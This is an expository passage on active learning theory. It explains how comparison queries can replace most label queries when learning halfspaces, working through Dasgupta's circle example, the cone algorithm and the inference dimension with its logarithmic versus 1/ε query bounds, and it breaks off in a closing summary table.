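# Comparison queries, enriched queries and the inference dimension

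## Labels, comparisons and how the cost of learning is counted

In a comparison query, a machine learning algorithm asks which of two examples is the more positive case, such as the sicker patient or the better-liked restaurant. Comparison queries belong to active learning, a branch of learning theory in which the algorithm (the "learner") chooses its own questions and tries to ask few of them. The usual question is the label query, a request for the class of one example. Labels cost money when a doctor or a paid annotator supplies them, and for many simple rules a learner limited to label queries can end up asking about nearly every example it has. An enriched query is any permitted question beyond a label query. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) showed that comparisons reduce the number of answers needed exponentially for some classes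 of rules and by no more than a constant factor for others. They also introduced the inference dimension, a number that separates the two cases.

### The rule and the guarantee

Behind each rule stands a real-valued score f. The rule gives an example x the label +1 if f(x) is zero or more, and −1 otherwise, so the label is the sign of the score. The rules that matter most here are halfspaces, for which

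f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b.

The vector x lists the measured features, ⟨w, x⟩ is their sum weighted by w, and b is a constant offset. The boundary, where f is zero, is a point in one dimension, a line in two and a hyperplane in general. A halfspace is homogeneous if b = 0, so its boundary passes through the origin, and affine otherwise.

Most of the theory assumes realizability, meaning that some rule in the class under study labels every example correctly. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, contrast this with the "agnostic" setting, in which the labels may follow any pattern and the learner only tries to come close to the best rule in the class. The classical bound on the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² in the agnostic setting and with 1/ε under realizability, where ε is the error allowed. Kane and colleagues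 defend realizability by arguing that a human annotator's rule is presumably simple. This makes it plausible that a simple rule exists, but does not show that the rule is a halfspace in the learner's features.

The guarantee has two parameters, the error ε and the confidence 1−δ. The learned rule must mislabel a fresh random example with probability at most ε. An unlucky sample can mislead any learner, so it only has to achieve this with probability at least 1−δ. It must do so for every distribution of examples and every true rule in the class, which makes the guarantee worst-case.

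The number of examples needed depends on how rich the class is. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. For affine halfspaces, d is one more than the number of features, so it is 3 in the plane.

A passive learner, which receives labels for randomly drawn examples and has no say in which, needs a number of labels proportional to

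(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Lower bounds of this form date from 1989, but the general upper bounds were larger by a logarithmic factor until *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed the gap with a majority vote over classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. With d = 3, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 600, up to a constant factor. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises this to about 6,000.

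To see where the 1/ε comes from, suppose two rules differ only on a region that holds a fraction ε of the examples. All m random draws miss that region with probability (1−ε)^m, or roughly e^(−εm), and if they do, the learner cannot tell the two rules apart. Pushing that probability below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε draws. Nearly all of these draws land outside the region, so their labels don't help distinguish the two rules.

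### Choosing from a pool

An active learner tries to avoid requesting those uninformative labels. In the pool-based version, it starts with a finite set of unlabelled examples, the pool, and chooses which example's label to request, one at a time. Its efficiency is measured by how many answers it needs, regardless of how many unlabelled examples it uses.

The standard illustration uses thresholds on the real line, where everything on one side of an unknown cut-off is positive and everything on the other side negative. In 2004 Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, pointed out that once the learner lays the pool out in order, the hidden labels form a run of one class followed by a run of the other, and only the place of the change is unknown. Kane and colleagues give the procedure for the case where the learner does not know which side is positive:

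1. Ask for the labels of the leftmost and the rightmost point. If they agree, every point between them has the same label, and the learner is done.
2. If they differ, ask for the label of the middle point, and keep the half whose two ends have opposite labels.
3. Repeat until two neighbouring points have opposite labels.

For n points this takes at most about log₂ n + 2 label queries, which is about 12 for 1,000 points and 22 for a million. No other choice of yes-or-no questions could do much better, because even when the learner knows which side is positive, there are n + 1 possible places for the change, and each answer can at best halve the number of places left.

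To guarantee an error of at most ε, the learner draws as many unlabelled examples as a passive learner would need labelled ones, finds all their labels by binary search, and runs any passive method on the labelled examples. The pool still has to grow like 1/ε, but the number of answers grows only like log(1/ε), so halving the error doubles the pool and adds one question. Theorists call this saving exponential, and the rest of the subject is largely an attempt to achieve it for rules more useful than a cut-off on a line. Dasgupta showed that label queries alone are not enough even for halfspaces in the plane, because some of them force the learner to ask about every point in the pool.

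### The comparison query

A comparison query takes two examples x₁ and x₂ and asks whether f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂). In an example from Kane and colleagues, a label query asks a customer whether she liked a restaurant, and a comparison query asks which of two restaurants she liked more. If the scores are 10 and 1,000, both labels are +1, and only the comparison shows that she liked one more than the other. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries*, give the medical example of asking a doctor which of two patients is sicker. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, note that assessing one patient precisely may require invasive sensors or diagnostic surgery, while comparing two patients may be fairly easy and accurate.

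The definition assumes a graded quantity behind the yes-or-no label, and authors differ on what that quantity is. In *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (2026), the higher-ranked example is the one more likely to belong to the positive class. Under realizability, however, every example has probability 0 or 1, so all the positives tie. Xu and colleagues therefore allow a separate score with no fixed relation to that probability, such as a patient's state of health or how much a handwritten digit looks like a 7. For a halfspace, the choice of f does not affect comparisons, because the boundary and its positive side determine f up to multiplication by a positive number. For richer classes, two scores can agree on every label and still rank the examples differently.

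When two points have the same label, a comparison shows which is nearer the boundary. The distance from x to the boundary of a halfspace is |f(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so distances are proportional to absolute scores. The nearer of two positive points is therefore the one with the lower score, while the nearer of two negative points is the one with the higher score, because −1 is closer to zero than −5. When the labels differ, a comparison doesn't show which point is nearer, because the positive point always has the higher score. Scores of 1 and −5 give the same answer as scores of 5 and −1, although the positive point is nearer in the first pair and farther in the second. Kane and colleagues describe the comparison query as a question about distance without stating this restriction, but their algorithm for the plane finds the nearest point among the positives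 and among the negatives separately, where that description is correct.

### Why some labels remain necessary

Comparisons alone cannot locate the boundary. Add a constant t to every score, and for any pair of examples

(f(x₁) + t) − (f(x₂) + t) = f(x₁) − f(x₂),

so every comparison comes out as before, while the boundary moves and labels can change. Take three patients with severity 2, 5 and 9, and let f be severity minus the cut-off for treatment. With a cut-off of 4 the second patient is positive, and with a cut-off of 7 the same patient is negative. A doctor who only ranks the three gives identical answers in both cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that a learner with both kinds of question needs at least as many labels as it takes to learn a threshold.

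Comparing the scores of two points in a halfspace cancels the offset b. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, write the difference as ⟨w, x₁ − x₂⟩. Comparisons therefore give information about which way the boundary faces, and the learner needs labels to find its position. This argument applies only to affine halfspaces. If the learner knows that the boundary passes through the origin, there is no offset to find, and comparisons can even replace labels when the pool contains both x and its mirror image −x, because the higher-scoring of the two is positive.

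A simple plan is to sort the whole pool by comparisons and then find the change of sign with about log n labels. This uses very few labels but many comparisons. Sorting 1,000 points by a standard method takes about 10,000 comparisons, whereas labelling them all takes 1,000 answers. Whether the plan is worthwhile therefore depends on what is counted. Xu and colleagues minimise labels and accept a number of comparisons that can exceed 1/ε, which makes sense if a label requires surgery and a comparison requires only a glance at two charts. Kane and colleagues ask when the total number of labels and comparisons can be logarithmic in 1/ε. This total is the query complexity, and it counts a comparison and a label equally. A learner that needs a small total cannot sort the pool, so it has to infer the labels of most points without asking anything about them.

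### Questions that resemble comparisons

Several other kinds of question appear in the same literature, and it is easy to confuse them with comparisons. The restaurant example separates them.

| Question | As put to a restaurant customer | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label query | Did you like this restaurant? | The sign of f(x) |
| Comparison query | Which of these two did you like more? | The sign of f(x₁) − f(x₂) |
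| Membership query | Would you like a restaurant with these features? | The sign of f at a point the learner may have made up |
| Same-cluster query | Do these two belong to the same group? | Whether the two examples share a class |
| Triplet query | Is the second more similar to the first than to the third? | Similarity between examples, which need not follow f |

A membership query also asks for a label, but the learner may construct the point to be labeled. This can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. For halfspaces in the plane, Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, give the number as order 1/ε when the learner must choose from a pool and order log(1/ε) when it may construct its points. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, allow only points that the distribution of examples could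 produce, and they observe that an exponentially large pool gives nearly the same power. A constructed input may be too unclear for any person to classify, and Kane and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum in which querying arbitrary points performed poorly. For halfspaces, a comparison of x₁ and x₂ is mathematically a membership query about the difference x₁ − x₂, with the offset removed, but the person answering sees two real examples instead of their difference.

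Answers to same-cluster questions don't show which of two restaurants the customer prefers. With two classes, swapping "liked" and "disliked" throughout changes none of the answers, and two restaurants scoring 10 and 1,000 count as the same. A triplet answer may be unrelated to quality, since two restaurants can be alike in serving noodles while the customer loves one and hates the other.

### What a set of answers settles

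A learner can sometimes work out a point's label without asking for it. The version space is the set of rules in the class that agree with every answer so far, whether about labels or comparisons. A set of answers infers the label of a point if every rule in the version space gives that point the same label. Under realizability, the true rule is in the version space as long as the answers are correct, so an inferred label, unlike a prediction, is certain to be right.

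A reliable learner outputs a label only when it is certain of it in this way, and otherwise says "I don't know". Kane and colleagues call such a learner "confident", while Hopkins and colleagues use an older name, "reliable and probably useful", or RPU. A learner that always abstains is reliable but useless, so a reliable learner is also judged by its coverage, the fraction of examples on which it does not abstain. A coverage target of at least 1−ε replaces the target for error.

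Ten points in order on a line illustrate all four terms. Suppose the learner has requested two labels and found that the third point is negative and the seventh is positive. The version space is now the set of thresholds between those two points. All of them label the first two points negative and the last three positive, so the learner has inferred five labels without requesting them. It must abstain on the fourth, fifth and sixth points, so its coverage of the pool is 70 per cent.

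Comparisons shrink the version space too. If x is positive and y scores at least as high, then f(y) ≥ f(x) ≥ 0, so the learner can infer that y is positive without requesting its label. This doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the learner has used a comparison on y instead of a label query. To reduce the total, the learner must infer the labels of points that appear in no query.

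## Half-planes: the same data labelled in three ways

Half-planes are halfspaces with two features, the simplest step up from thresholds. Dasgupta used points on a circle to prove that label queries already fail on them.

### Why labels fail on a circle

When n points lie on a circle, a line that passes just inside the circle at one of them separates that point from all the others, and a line that misses the circle separates nothing. The learner therefore has to distinguish at least n + 1 half-planes, one containing no points and n containing exactly one point each. If the true half-plane contains no points, every label query returns "negative" and rules out only one of these, the half-plane containing just the queried point. After n − 1 queries the last point could still be positive, so the learner has to request all n labels. This holds for any order of queries and any spacing of the points.

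The number of candidates is not the obstacle. Naming one of n + 1 candidates takes log₂(n + 1) bits, which is just under 10 for n = 1,000. Ten yes-or-no questions would be enough if each of them halved the candidates, starting with "Is there a positive point among the first 500?" But a label query concerns a single point, and its answer is almost always "no". The expected information in a yes-or-no answer is

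H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where p is the probability of "yes". This reaches its maximum of one bit at p = ½ and falls towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. If all 1,001 candidates are equally likely, the first label query has p = 1/1,001 and yields about 0.011 bits. The yield rises as the learner eliminates candidates, but slowly, and after 500 negative answers it is still only about 0.02 bits. The search takes 501 queries on average and 1,000 at worst.

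Choosing more cleverly which labels to request doesn't help. Dasgupta studied the greedy rule of always requesting the label that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. With N equally likely candidates, this rule needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many labels as the best possible strategy. But on the circle, the most even split is one candidate against all the rest, so even the best possible strategy needs many labels.

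Allowing some error doesn't help much either. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), Dasgupta divided the circle into 1/ε arcs, each holding a fraction ε of the examples, and considered half-planes that cut off a single arc. The learner must query points in about half of the arcs to have an even chance of identifying the right one. This takes on the order of 1/ε labels, no better than passive learning.

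Half-planes can label a thousand points on a circle in 999,002 ways, and only 1,001 of these labellings have at most one positive point. If the labelling is drawn at random from all the possible ones, a learner needs on the order of log n labels on average, where n is the number of points. It requests the labels of random points until it has seen both classes, then uses binary search to find the two places where the label changes. The first stage takes about 1/i labels if the rarer class makes up a fraction i of the points, so on the circle a learner needs many labels when one class is rare, as when a clinic looks for an uncommon disease. In general, a learner can need many labels even when the classes are balanced, because Dasgupta added a third dimension and one extra point to the circle example to make an equally hard one with balanced classes.

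### What a comparison adds

Jamieson and Nowak (2011) point out in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that a comparison also yields at most one bit, because it is a yes-or-no question. Comparisons do better on the circle because their answers are harder to predict.

Suppose the 1,000 points are now evenly spaced around the circle. The weight vector w points towards the positive side, and scores fall steadily in both directions from the place on the circle that w points to. Comparing two points shows which is nearer to that place, and so which half of the circle contains it. A well-chosen first comparison leaves 500 points that could have the highest score, the next leaves 250, and ten comparisons leave one. The learner then requests that point's label. If it is negative, every point is negative. If it is positive and the learner knows that at most one point is, the learner is finished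 after 11 queries instead of as many as 1,000. Without that knowledge, the learner needs about nine more labels on each side to find where the positive points end, or about 29 queries in all.

Each of the ten comparisons gives almost a full bit of information, whereas the first label query on the same data gives a hundredth of a bit. Comparisons lose this advantage when their answers are predictable too. For example, comparing a point known to be positive with one known to be negative gives no information.

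### The cone algorithm

The search above relies on the points lying on a circle. For points anywhere in the plane, Kane and colleagues give an algorithm that works in rounds:

1. Draw 30 points at random from those that still have no label.
2. Request the labels of all 30.
3. Use comparisons to find q, the positive point with the lowest score, and v, the negative point with the highest. These are the sampled points nearest the boundary on either side.
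4. Draw the convex hull of the positive points, which is the polygon that a rubber band stretched around them would form. The point q is one of its corners. Call the neighbouring corners p and r. Do the same for the negative points, and call the neighbours of v on their hull u and z.
5. Form the cone with its tip at q and its sides running through p and r without end. Label every point inside it positive. Label every point inside the matching cone at v negative.
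6. Start again with the points that remain, until none do.

Finding the lowest of m scores takes m − 1 comparisons, so a round uses 30 labels and at most 29 comparisons, which Kane and colleagues round up to 60 queries. Step 5 uses no queries, because the learner can test whether a point lies in a cone by checking which side of two known lines it falls on.

The labels in step 5 are always correct. Any point y in the cone at q has the form

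y = q + α(p − q) + β(r − q), with α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0.

The score f is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the differences, so

f(y) = f(q) + α(f(p) − f(q)) + β(f(r) − f(q)).

Both brackets are zero or more, because q has the lowest score among the positive points in the sample. Hence f(y) ≥ f(q) ≥ 0, and y is positive. In the other cone the brackets are zero or less, because v has the highest score among the negative points. Hence f(y) ≤ f(v) < 0, and y is negative. The proof uses only the order of the scores, which the comparisons supply.

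Suppose the points q = (2, 2), p = (1, 4) and r = (5, 1) are all positive, and the learner wants to label y = (3, 5), which lies outside their triangle. The three labels alone don't determine the label of y, because the rule "positive if x₁ + x₂ is at most 7" fits all three and makes y negative. But that rule gives q the highest score of the three. Once comparisons show that q has the lowest score, they exclude this rule and every other rule that makes y negative, because y = q + 2(p − q) + (r − q) lies in the cone. When all the labels in a sample agree, a learner with labels alone can infer only the labels of points inside the hull, while comparisons extend the inference to an unbounded cone.

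The hull of a sample of points on a circle contains no other point of the circle, so 30 negative labels don't determine the label of any of the other 970 points. But the cone at v contains every point of the circle except those in the two gaps between v and its neighbours in the sample. If all 30 sampled points are negative, these gaps make up about a tenth of the circle on average, so one round of at most 60 queries labels about 900 of the 1,000 points.

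With more comparisons, the learner could widen the cone. Any two sampled points with f(a) ≥ f(b) give a direction, a − b, in which the score never falls, and the learner can follow that direction from q. Hopkins and colleagues, in their work on bounded memory, use the widest cone that such directions form. They prove that when the sampled points all belong to one class, this cone contains every point whose label the learner can infer from the answers. Five points are enough to define the cone, so the learner can discard the rest of the sample.

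Step 6 matters as much as the comparisons. Each new sample comes only from points that are still undecided, which lie closer and closer to the boundary. Hopkins and colleagues, in their paper on linear classifiers, showed what happens without this step, using a disc of evenly spread examples and two parallel boundaries. One boundary cuts off a cap holding a fraction 2ε of the disc, and the other only touches the disc at the tip of the cap. The two rules share a weight vector, so they give the same answer to every comparison, and their labels differ only inside the cap. A passive learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε draws, even if it receives every label and comparison on its sample.

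### A pool of a million points

Suppose a learner has a pool of 1,000,000 points in the plane and wants to label every point correctly. The simplest method is to request all 1,000,000 labels.

The second method sorts the objects and then searches, which here takes about 20 million comparisons and 20 labels. A better sorting routine would save little, because a million objects have 1,000,000! possible orders. Identifying one of them takes about 18.5 million bits, and each comparison gives at most one bit.

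Kane and colleagues prove that each round of the cone algorithm labels at least half of the remaining points with probability at least one half, because only six of the sampled points determine the two cones. Labelling a million points takes about 20 successful rounds, and each success takes at most two rounds on average. The algorithm therefore needs at most about 40 rounds on average, with 60 queries in each.

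| Method | Labels | Comparisons | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every point | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Sort, then search | 20 | about 20,000,000 | about 20,000,000 |
| Cone algorithm | about 1,200 | about 1,200 | about 2,400 |

The figure for the cones is an upper bound on the average number of queries, and the circle suggests that many rounds label far more than half of the remaining points. The bound grows slowly, by about 400 queries when the pool becomes ten times as large. For pools smaller than about 1,200 points the bound is not useful, because it exceeds the number of queries needed to label every point directly.

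Sorting uses the fewest labels in the table but the most answers overall. It needs 20 labels instead of a million, a large saving for Xu and colleagues, who aim to reduce labels. But it needs 20 times as many answers in total as using no comparisons at all. A result about labels is little guide to the total number of answers, and vice versa, so any claim that comparisons make learning more efficient should specify which of the two is being reduced.

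On these figures, sorting is cheaper than labelling everything if a label costs more than about 20 times as much as a comparison, and cheaper than the cone algorithm if it costs more than about 17,000 times as much. If a comparison costs ten cents, those thresholds are about $2 and $1,700 per label. A label that requires surgery could cost more than $1,700. A label from a paid annotator who looks at a photograph would probably cost less than 20 comparisons, because comparing two photographs takes at least as long as judging one.

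The cone algorithm also assumes more than sorting does. It needs the features of every point, and the score must be linear in them. If a doctor's sense of severity is a curved function of the measurements, the cones can produce wrong labels. Sorting doesn't need the features and assumes only that the comparisons reflect a single order, with the negatives at one end and the positives at the other. This is why the number of labels that Xu and colleagues need doesn't grow with the complexity of the class.

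A learner that knows the features, however, can sort with far fewer comparisons than the table implies. Jamieson and Nowak study rankings by distance from an unknown reference point, and show that this model also covers linear scores. With d known features, n objects allow only about n^(2d) such rankings instead of n!. Their algorithm goes through the pairs in sequence and asks for a comparison only if the earlier answers don't already determine it. If the ranking is drawn at random from the possible ones, the algorithm needs on average at most a constant multiple of d log n comparisons. If the pairs were chosen at random instead, almost all of them would have to be compared.

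For a linear score in the plane, the direction of w alone fixes the order of the points, and each comparison shows which side of a known line through the origin w points to. A million points form about 500 billion pairs, and so at most that many lines. The learner finds the complete order in about 40 comparisons by always choosing the pair whose line splits the remaining range of directions most evenly. Locating the boundary needs another 20 labels, so labelling the whole pool takes about 60 queries, far fewer than the bound for the cone algorithm.

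This shortcut depends on the plane, where directions form a circle that a learner can search by halving, just as it searches a line for a threshold. In three dimensions, directions form a sphere, which has no order that allows this kind of search. The reasoning behind the cones works without an order because it requires only that the answers about a few points determine the labels of many others. Kane and colleagues built their general theory on that property.

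## The inference dimension and the theorem it supports

The cone algorithm depends on the geometry of the plane, and most classes of rules have no such cones. Kane and colleagues therefore defined a measure that doesn't rely on geometry. The inference dimension is how large a set of points must be before the answers about some of them are guaranteed to determine the label of another. They proved that if it is finite, the number of answers a learner needs grows only like log(1/ε), and that if it is infinite, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε answers in the worst case.

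### The definition

The definition of an inferable point assumes a fixed set of possible examples, a fixed class of rules and fixed kinds of question that the learner may ask. A point x in a finite set S of examples is inferable if the answers to all permitted questions involving only the other points of S determine the label of x. With labels and comparisons, those answers are the labels of the other points and their order by score.

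The inference dimension is the smallest k such that every set of k points contains an inferable point, whichever rule in the class is the true one. If no such k exists, the dimension is infinite.

Which point is inferable may depend on the true rule, and the learner need not know it in advance. But the condition must hold for every set of k points and every rule, so a single set of 1,000 points with no inferable point under one rule makes the dimension greater than 1,000. Any set larger than k also has an inferable point, because it contains a set of k points and extra answers can only shrink the version space.

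The inference dimension depends on both the class and the permitted questions. Allowing a new kind of question can lower it but never raise it.

### Thresholds and half-planes

For thresholds on a line, where either side may be the positive one, the dimension is 3. If three points all have the same label, the labels of the outer two determine the label of the middle one. Otherwise, one outer point differs from the other two. If it is the third, the labels of the second and third points show which side of the cut-off is positive, and this determines the label of the first. The same argument works in reverse if it is the first. Two points are not enough, because the cut-off may or may not fall between them, so the label of one doesn't determine the label of the other. Comparisons don't change the dimension, because setting aside one of two points leaves only one point, with nothing to compare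 it with.

Half-planes have infinite inference dimension with labels alone. If any number of points lie on a circle and the true half-plane contains none of them, no point is inferable from the others. Kane and colleagues show that the dimension is at most 7 when comparisons are added. Any seven points include four with the same label, and among any four points with the same label, one is inferable from the others.

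To see why, suppose the four points are positive. If one of them lies in the triangle formed by the other three, the labels of those three alone imply that it is positive. If none does, the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. Let q be the corner with the lowest score. The opposite corner lies inside the cone at q, so it must be positive, as in the cone algorithm. For four negative points, the same argument works with q as the corner with the highest score.

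In a footnote, Kane and colleagues give the exact value as 5 without proving it, but a proof is short. Among five points, the argument above fails only if three have one label and two have the other. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be positive, in order of rising score, and let n₂ and n₁ be negative, also in rising order. The score does not fall along any of the steps p₂ − p₁, p₃ − p₂ and n₁ − n₂. The directions in which a linear score does not fall make up half of all directions, so one of these steps points between the other two and is a sum of non-negative multiples of them. (If scores tie, the tied points can be numbered so that this still holds.)

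- If p₃ − p₂ is the step in between, the answers about the other four points show that the score does not fall from p₂ to p₃. Hence p₃ is positive.
- If n₁ − n₂ is in between, the answers about the other four show that n₂ scores no higher than n₁. Hence n₂ is negative.
- If p₂ − p₁ is in between, then p₂ − p₁ = α(p₃ − p₂) + β(n₁ − n₂) with α and β at least zero. Adding α(p₂ − p₁) to both sides gives (1 + α)(p₂ − p₁) = α(p₃ − p₁) + β(n₁ − n₂). The right-hand side no longer contains p₂, and the answers about the other four points show that the score does not fall along it. Hence p₂ is positive.

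Four points can fail. Let the score be the first coordinate, and take A = (−1.5, −1), B = (−0.5, 0), C = (0.5, 0) and D = (1.5, −1). A and B are negative, C and D are positive, and the scores rise from A to D. Each point has a rival rule that reproduces every answer about the other three and changes its label:

| Point | Rival score | Score of that point under the rival | Label changes to |
|---|---|---|---|
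| A | x₁ − 2x₂ | 0.5 | positive |
| B | x₁ + 1 | 0.5 | positive |
| C | x₁ − 1 | −0.5 | negative |
| D | x₁ + 2x₂ | −0.5 | negative |

The result for half-planes also covers a class on the line. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studies rules whose score is a polynomial in a single feature, and shows that with labels alone the inference dimension is already infinite for quadratics. For example, the score x² labels every positive whole number positive. For any one number y, the score (x − y)² − 1/16 labels y negative and every other whole number positive, so the label of y can't be inferred from the labels of the others. Comparisons bring the dimension down to at most 5, because a quadratic in x is a linear function of the pair (x, x²), so the quadratic rules are half-planes applied to points on a parabola.

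### The VC dimension and the star number

The VC dimension measures how many labellings a class allows and does not depend on which queries the learner may ask. For half-planes it is 3 with or without comparisons, while allowing comparisons lowers the inference dimension from infinity to 5. The VC dimension determines how many examples the learner has to draw, and the inference dimension determines whether the learner can label them with few queries.

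*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced a more closely related quantity, the star number, for learners that have only labels. A star set is a set of points with a central rule and, for each point, another rule that disagrees with the central one at that point and nowhere else in the set. The star number is the size of the largest star set. Points on a circle form a star set for half-planes, where the central rule is a half-plane that contains none of the points.

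When the learner can ask only for labels, a star set is exactly a set in which no point is inferable under the central rule, so the inference dimension is the star number plus one. For thresholds the star number is 2 and the inference dimension is 3, and for half-planes both are infinite. Hanneke and Yang also found that several older measures of the difficulty of active learning, each defined for a particular distribution or data set, equal the star number in the worst case.

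The star number and the VC dimension can both be defined using a graph. For a given set of points, the graph has a dot for every labelling that the class allows, and a line joins two dots if their labellings differ at exactly one point. The star number is the largest number of lines that meet at any dot, over all sets of points. The VC dimension is the dimension of the largest complete cube in any such graph. For 1,000 points on a circle, 1,000 lines meet at the all-negative labelling, but no cube in the graph has more than three dimensions. The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension, and it can be infinite when the VC dimension is finite.

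Some classes have a star number that is finite but large. For intervals within [0, 1] that are at least w wide, Hanneke and Yang place it between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, so for w = 0.01 it lies between 200 and 202. Their bounds imply that a learner that uses only labels may need on the order of 1/ε of them until ε falls to about 1/200, and that for smaller ε the number grows only with log(1/ε).

### Most points in a random sample are inferable

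The earlier analysis of the cone algorithm used the fact that six points determine both cones. The general proof requires only that the inference dimension is some finite k. It has three steps, the first of which concerns any 4k + 1 points.

Since there are at least k points, one of them is inferable. After we set it aside, the remaining 4k points contain another that is inferable among them. This second point is also inferable in the full set, because returning the first point only adds answers. By repeating this step, Kane and colleagues count 3k + 1 inferable points. The process can run for one more step, since it stops only when k − 1 points are left, but the theorem doesn't need the extra point.

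The second step is a symmetry argument. Draw 4k + 1 random examples and hide one of them. All the examples come from the same distribution, so the hidden one is equally likely to be any of the 4k + 1. The chance that it is inferable from the rest is therefore at least

(3k + 1) / (4k + 1) ≥ 3/4.

The visible points are a random sample of 4k, and the hidden point is a fresh random example. This chance is therefore the expected coverage of a reliable learner that asks every permitted question about its sample and labels whatever the answers determine. For half-planes with comparisons, k = 5. At least 16 of any 21 points can be inferred from the other 20, so a random sample of 20 gives expected coverage of at least 16/21, or 76 per cent.

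The sample can have any size m, not only 4k. Among any m + 1 points, at most k − 1 cannot be inferred from the answers about the others, so a sample of size m leaves an expected fraction of at most (k − 1)/(m + 1) undecided. Hopkins and colleagues, in their paper on linear classifiers, conclude that a reliable passive learner, which receives all the answers about a random sample, needs on the order of k/ε examples. For half-planes, 399 examples are enough for an average coverage of 99 per cent.

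### Repeating on what is left

The third step turns one sample into a labelling of the whole pool. If the expected uncovered fraction is at most one quarter, the chance that more than half remains uncovered is at most one half, because otherwise the average would exceed one quarter. A random sample of 4k points therefore settles at least half of the pool with probability at least one half. The algorithm follows directly:

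1. Draw 4k points at random from those that are still unlabelled.
2. Ask enough questions to learn the answers to all the permitted ones about these points.
3. Label every point in the pool whose label the answers determine.
4. Repeat with the points that remain.

A round that settles at least half of the remaining points takes at most two attempts on average, and about log₂ n such rounds exhaust a pool of n points. If q(m) is the number of questions it takes to learn all the answers about m points, the expected total is at most

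2 q(4k) log₂ n.

Theorists call this kind of repetition boosting. The points that survive a round are distributed differently from the original pool, but the guarantee still applies because the definition covers every set of k points. If the definition covered only typical sets, the guarantee would hold in the first round but not in later ones.

With labels alone, q(4k) is 4k. With comparisons, the learner requests all the labels and sorts the points, which takes about m + m log₂ m queries for m points. The total number of queries is then of order k log k log n.

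For half-planes, q(20) is about 106, and the bound for a pool of a million points is about 4,200 queries. The cone algorithm's bound was lower, at 2,400, because it does not sort its sample and so makes fewer queries in each round. Much of the 4,200 comes from looseness in the proof. Kane, Lovett and Moran (2017), in *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems*, track the average number of surviving points directly instead of dividing the rounds into successes and failures. With samples of 20, this method shows that at most 5/21 of the points survive a round on average. A million points then take about 11 rounds, or roughly 1,150 queries.

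The learner can also send its questions in batches. Sorting requires waiting for one answer before choosing the next comparison, but 20 points have only 190 pairs, so the learner can submit all of them at once, along with the 20 label queries. That makes about 2,300 queries in 11 batches. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point out that each exchange with the people who answer can have a high overhead, so it may be worth doubling the number of questions to avoid hundreds of exchanges.

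To reach a target error, the learner labels a pool of the size that passive learning requires, as it did with thresholds. The number of queries is of order

q(4k) × (log(d/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where d is the VC dimension. For half-planes, dividing ε by ten makes the pool ten times larger but adds fewer than two rounds, or about 170 queries.

This bound also requires d to be finite, which follows from a finite inference dimension when the questions are labels and comparisons. If the class can label d points in all 2^d ways, finding the right labelling takes at least d yes-or-no answers on average. The algorithm uses only a fixed multiple of log d answers, which is fewer than d when d is large, so d cannot be arbitrarily large.

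### The lower bound

The converse depends on how many points a single query can involve. Kane and colleagues call a query t-local if the scores of at most t points determine its answer. A label query is 1-local and a comparison query is 2-local. The query "Is there a positive point among the first 500?", which would start an efficient search on the circle, is 500-local.

Suppose the inference dimension is larger than k. Then there is a set Z of k points and a rule c for which no point of Z is inferable from the rest. That is, for every point z in Z, some other rule c_z agrees with c on every permitted query about the rest of Z but gives z the opposite label. Let c be the true rule, and suppose the learner has made fewer than k/t queries. Each query involves at most t points, so at least one point z in Z appears in none of them. Both c and c_z then fit all the answers, so the learner cannot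 determine the label of z. The learner therefore needs at least k/t queries, which is k for label queries and k/2 for comparisons.

A learner that is allowed a small error still needs many queries. Suppose the examples are uniformly distributed over Z, so each point has probability 1/k, and an adversary picks the true rule at random from the rules c_z. If the learner makes fewer than k/(2t) queries, they involve fewer than half of the points. With probability at least one half, the point z that defines the true rule is not among them. The learner must then guess z from at least k/2 remaining points, and succeeds with probability at most 2/k. For k of 3 or more, it therefore has an error of at least 1/k with probability at least 1/6. Kane and colleagues state this result for any learner that makes fewer than k/t queries, but their proof covers only those that make fewer than k/(2t). This factor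 of two doesn't change the growth rate.

Locality also explains why the theory does not extend to membership queries. If the learner may construct points, it can ask for the label of x without using any other point of S, so every point becomes trivially inferable. Wang and Dughmi looked for a quantity that separates easy classes from hard ones with membership queries. They began with the teaching dimension, which is equivalent to the star number when the learner chooses from a pool, and showed that its natural extension to constructed points does not separate these classes. They proposed a replacement based on how well a query can halve the remaining rules, but it is still a conjecture.

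### Logarithmic or proportional to 1/ε

Together, the two bounds show that the worst-case number of queries grows like either log(1/ε) or 1/ε, never at an intermediate rate such as 1/√ε. If the inference dimension is finite, the number of queries grows like log(1/ε) for every distribution of examples. If it is infinite, sets like Z exist for every k, and setting k = 1/ε shows that for every ε some distribution requires on the order of 1/ε queries, as in passive learning.

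| Class | Questions | VC dimension | Inference dimension | Worst-case growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, either side positive | Labels | 2 | 3 | log(1/ε) |
| Intervals in [0, 1] at least 0.01 wide | Labels | 2 | 201 to 203 | log(1/ε) |
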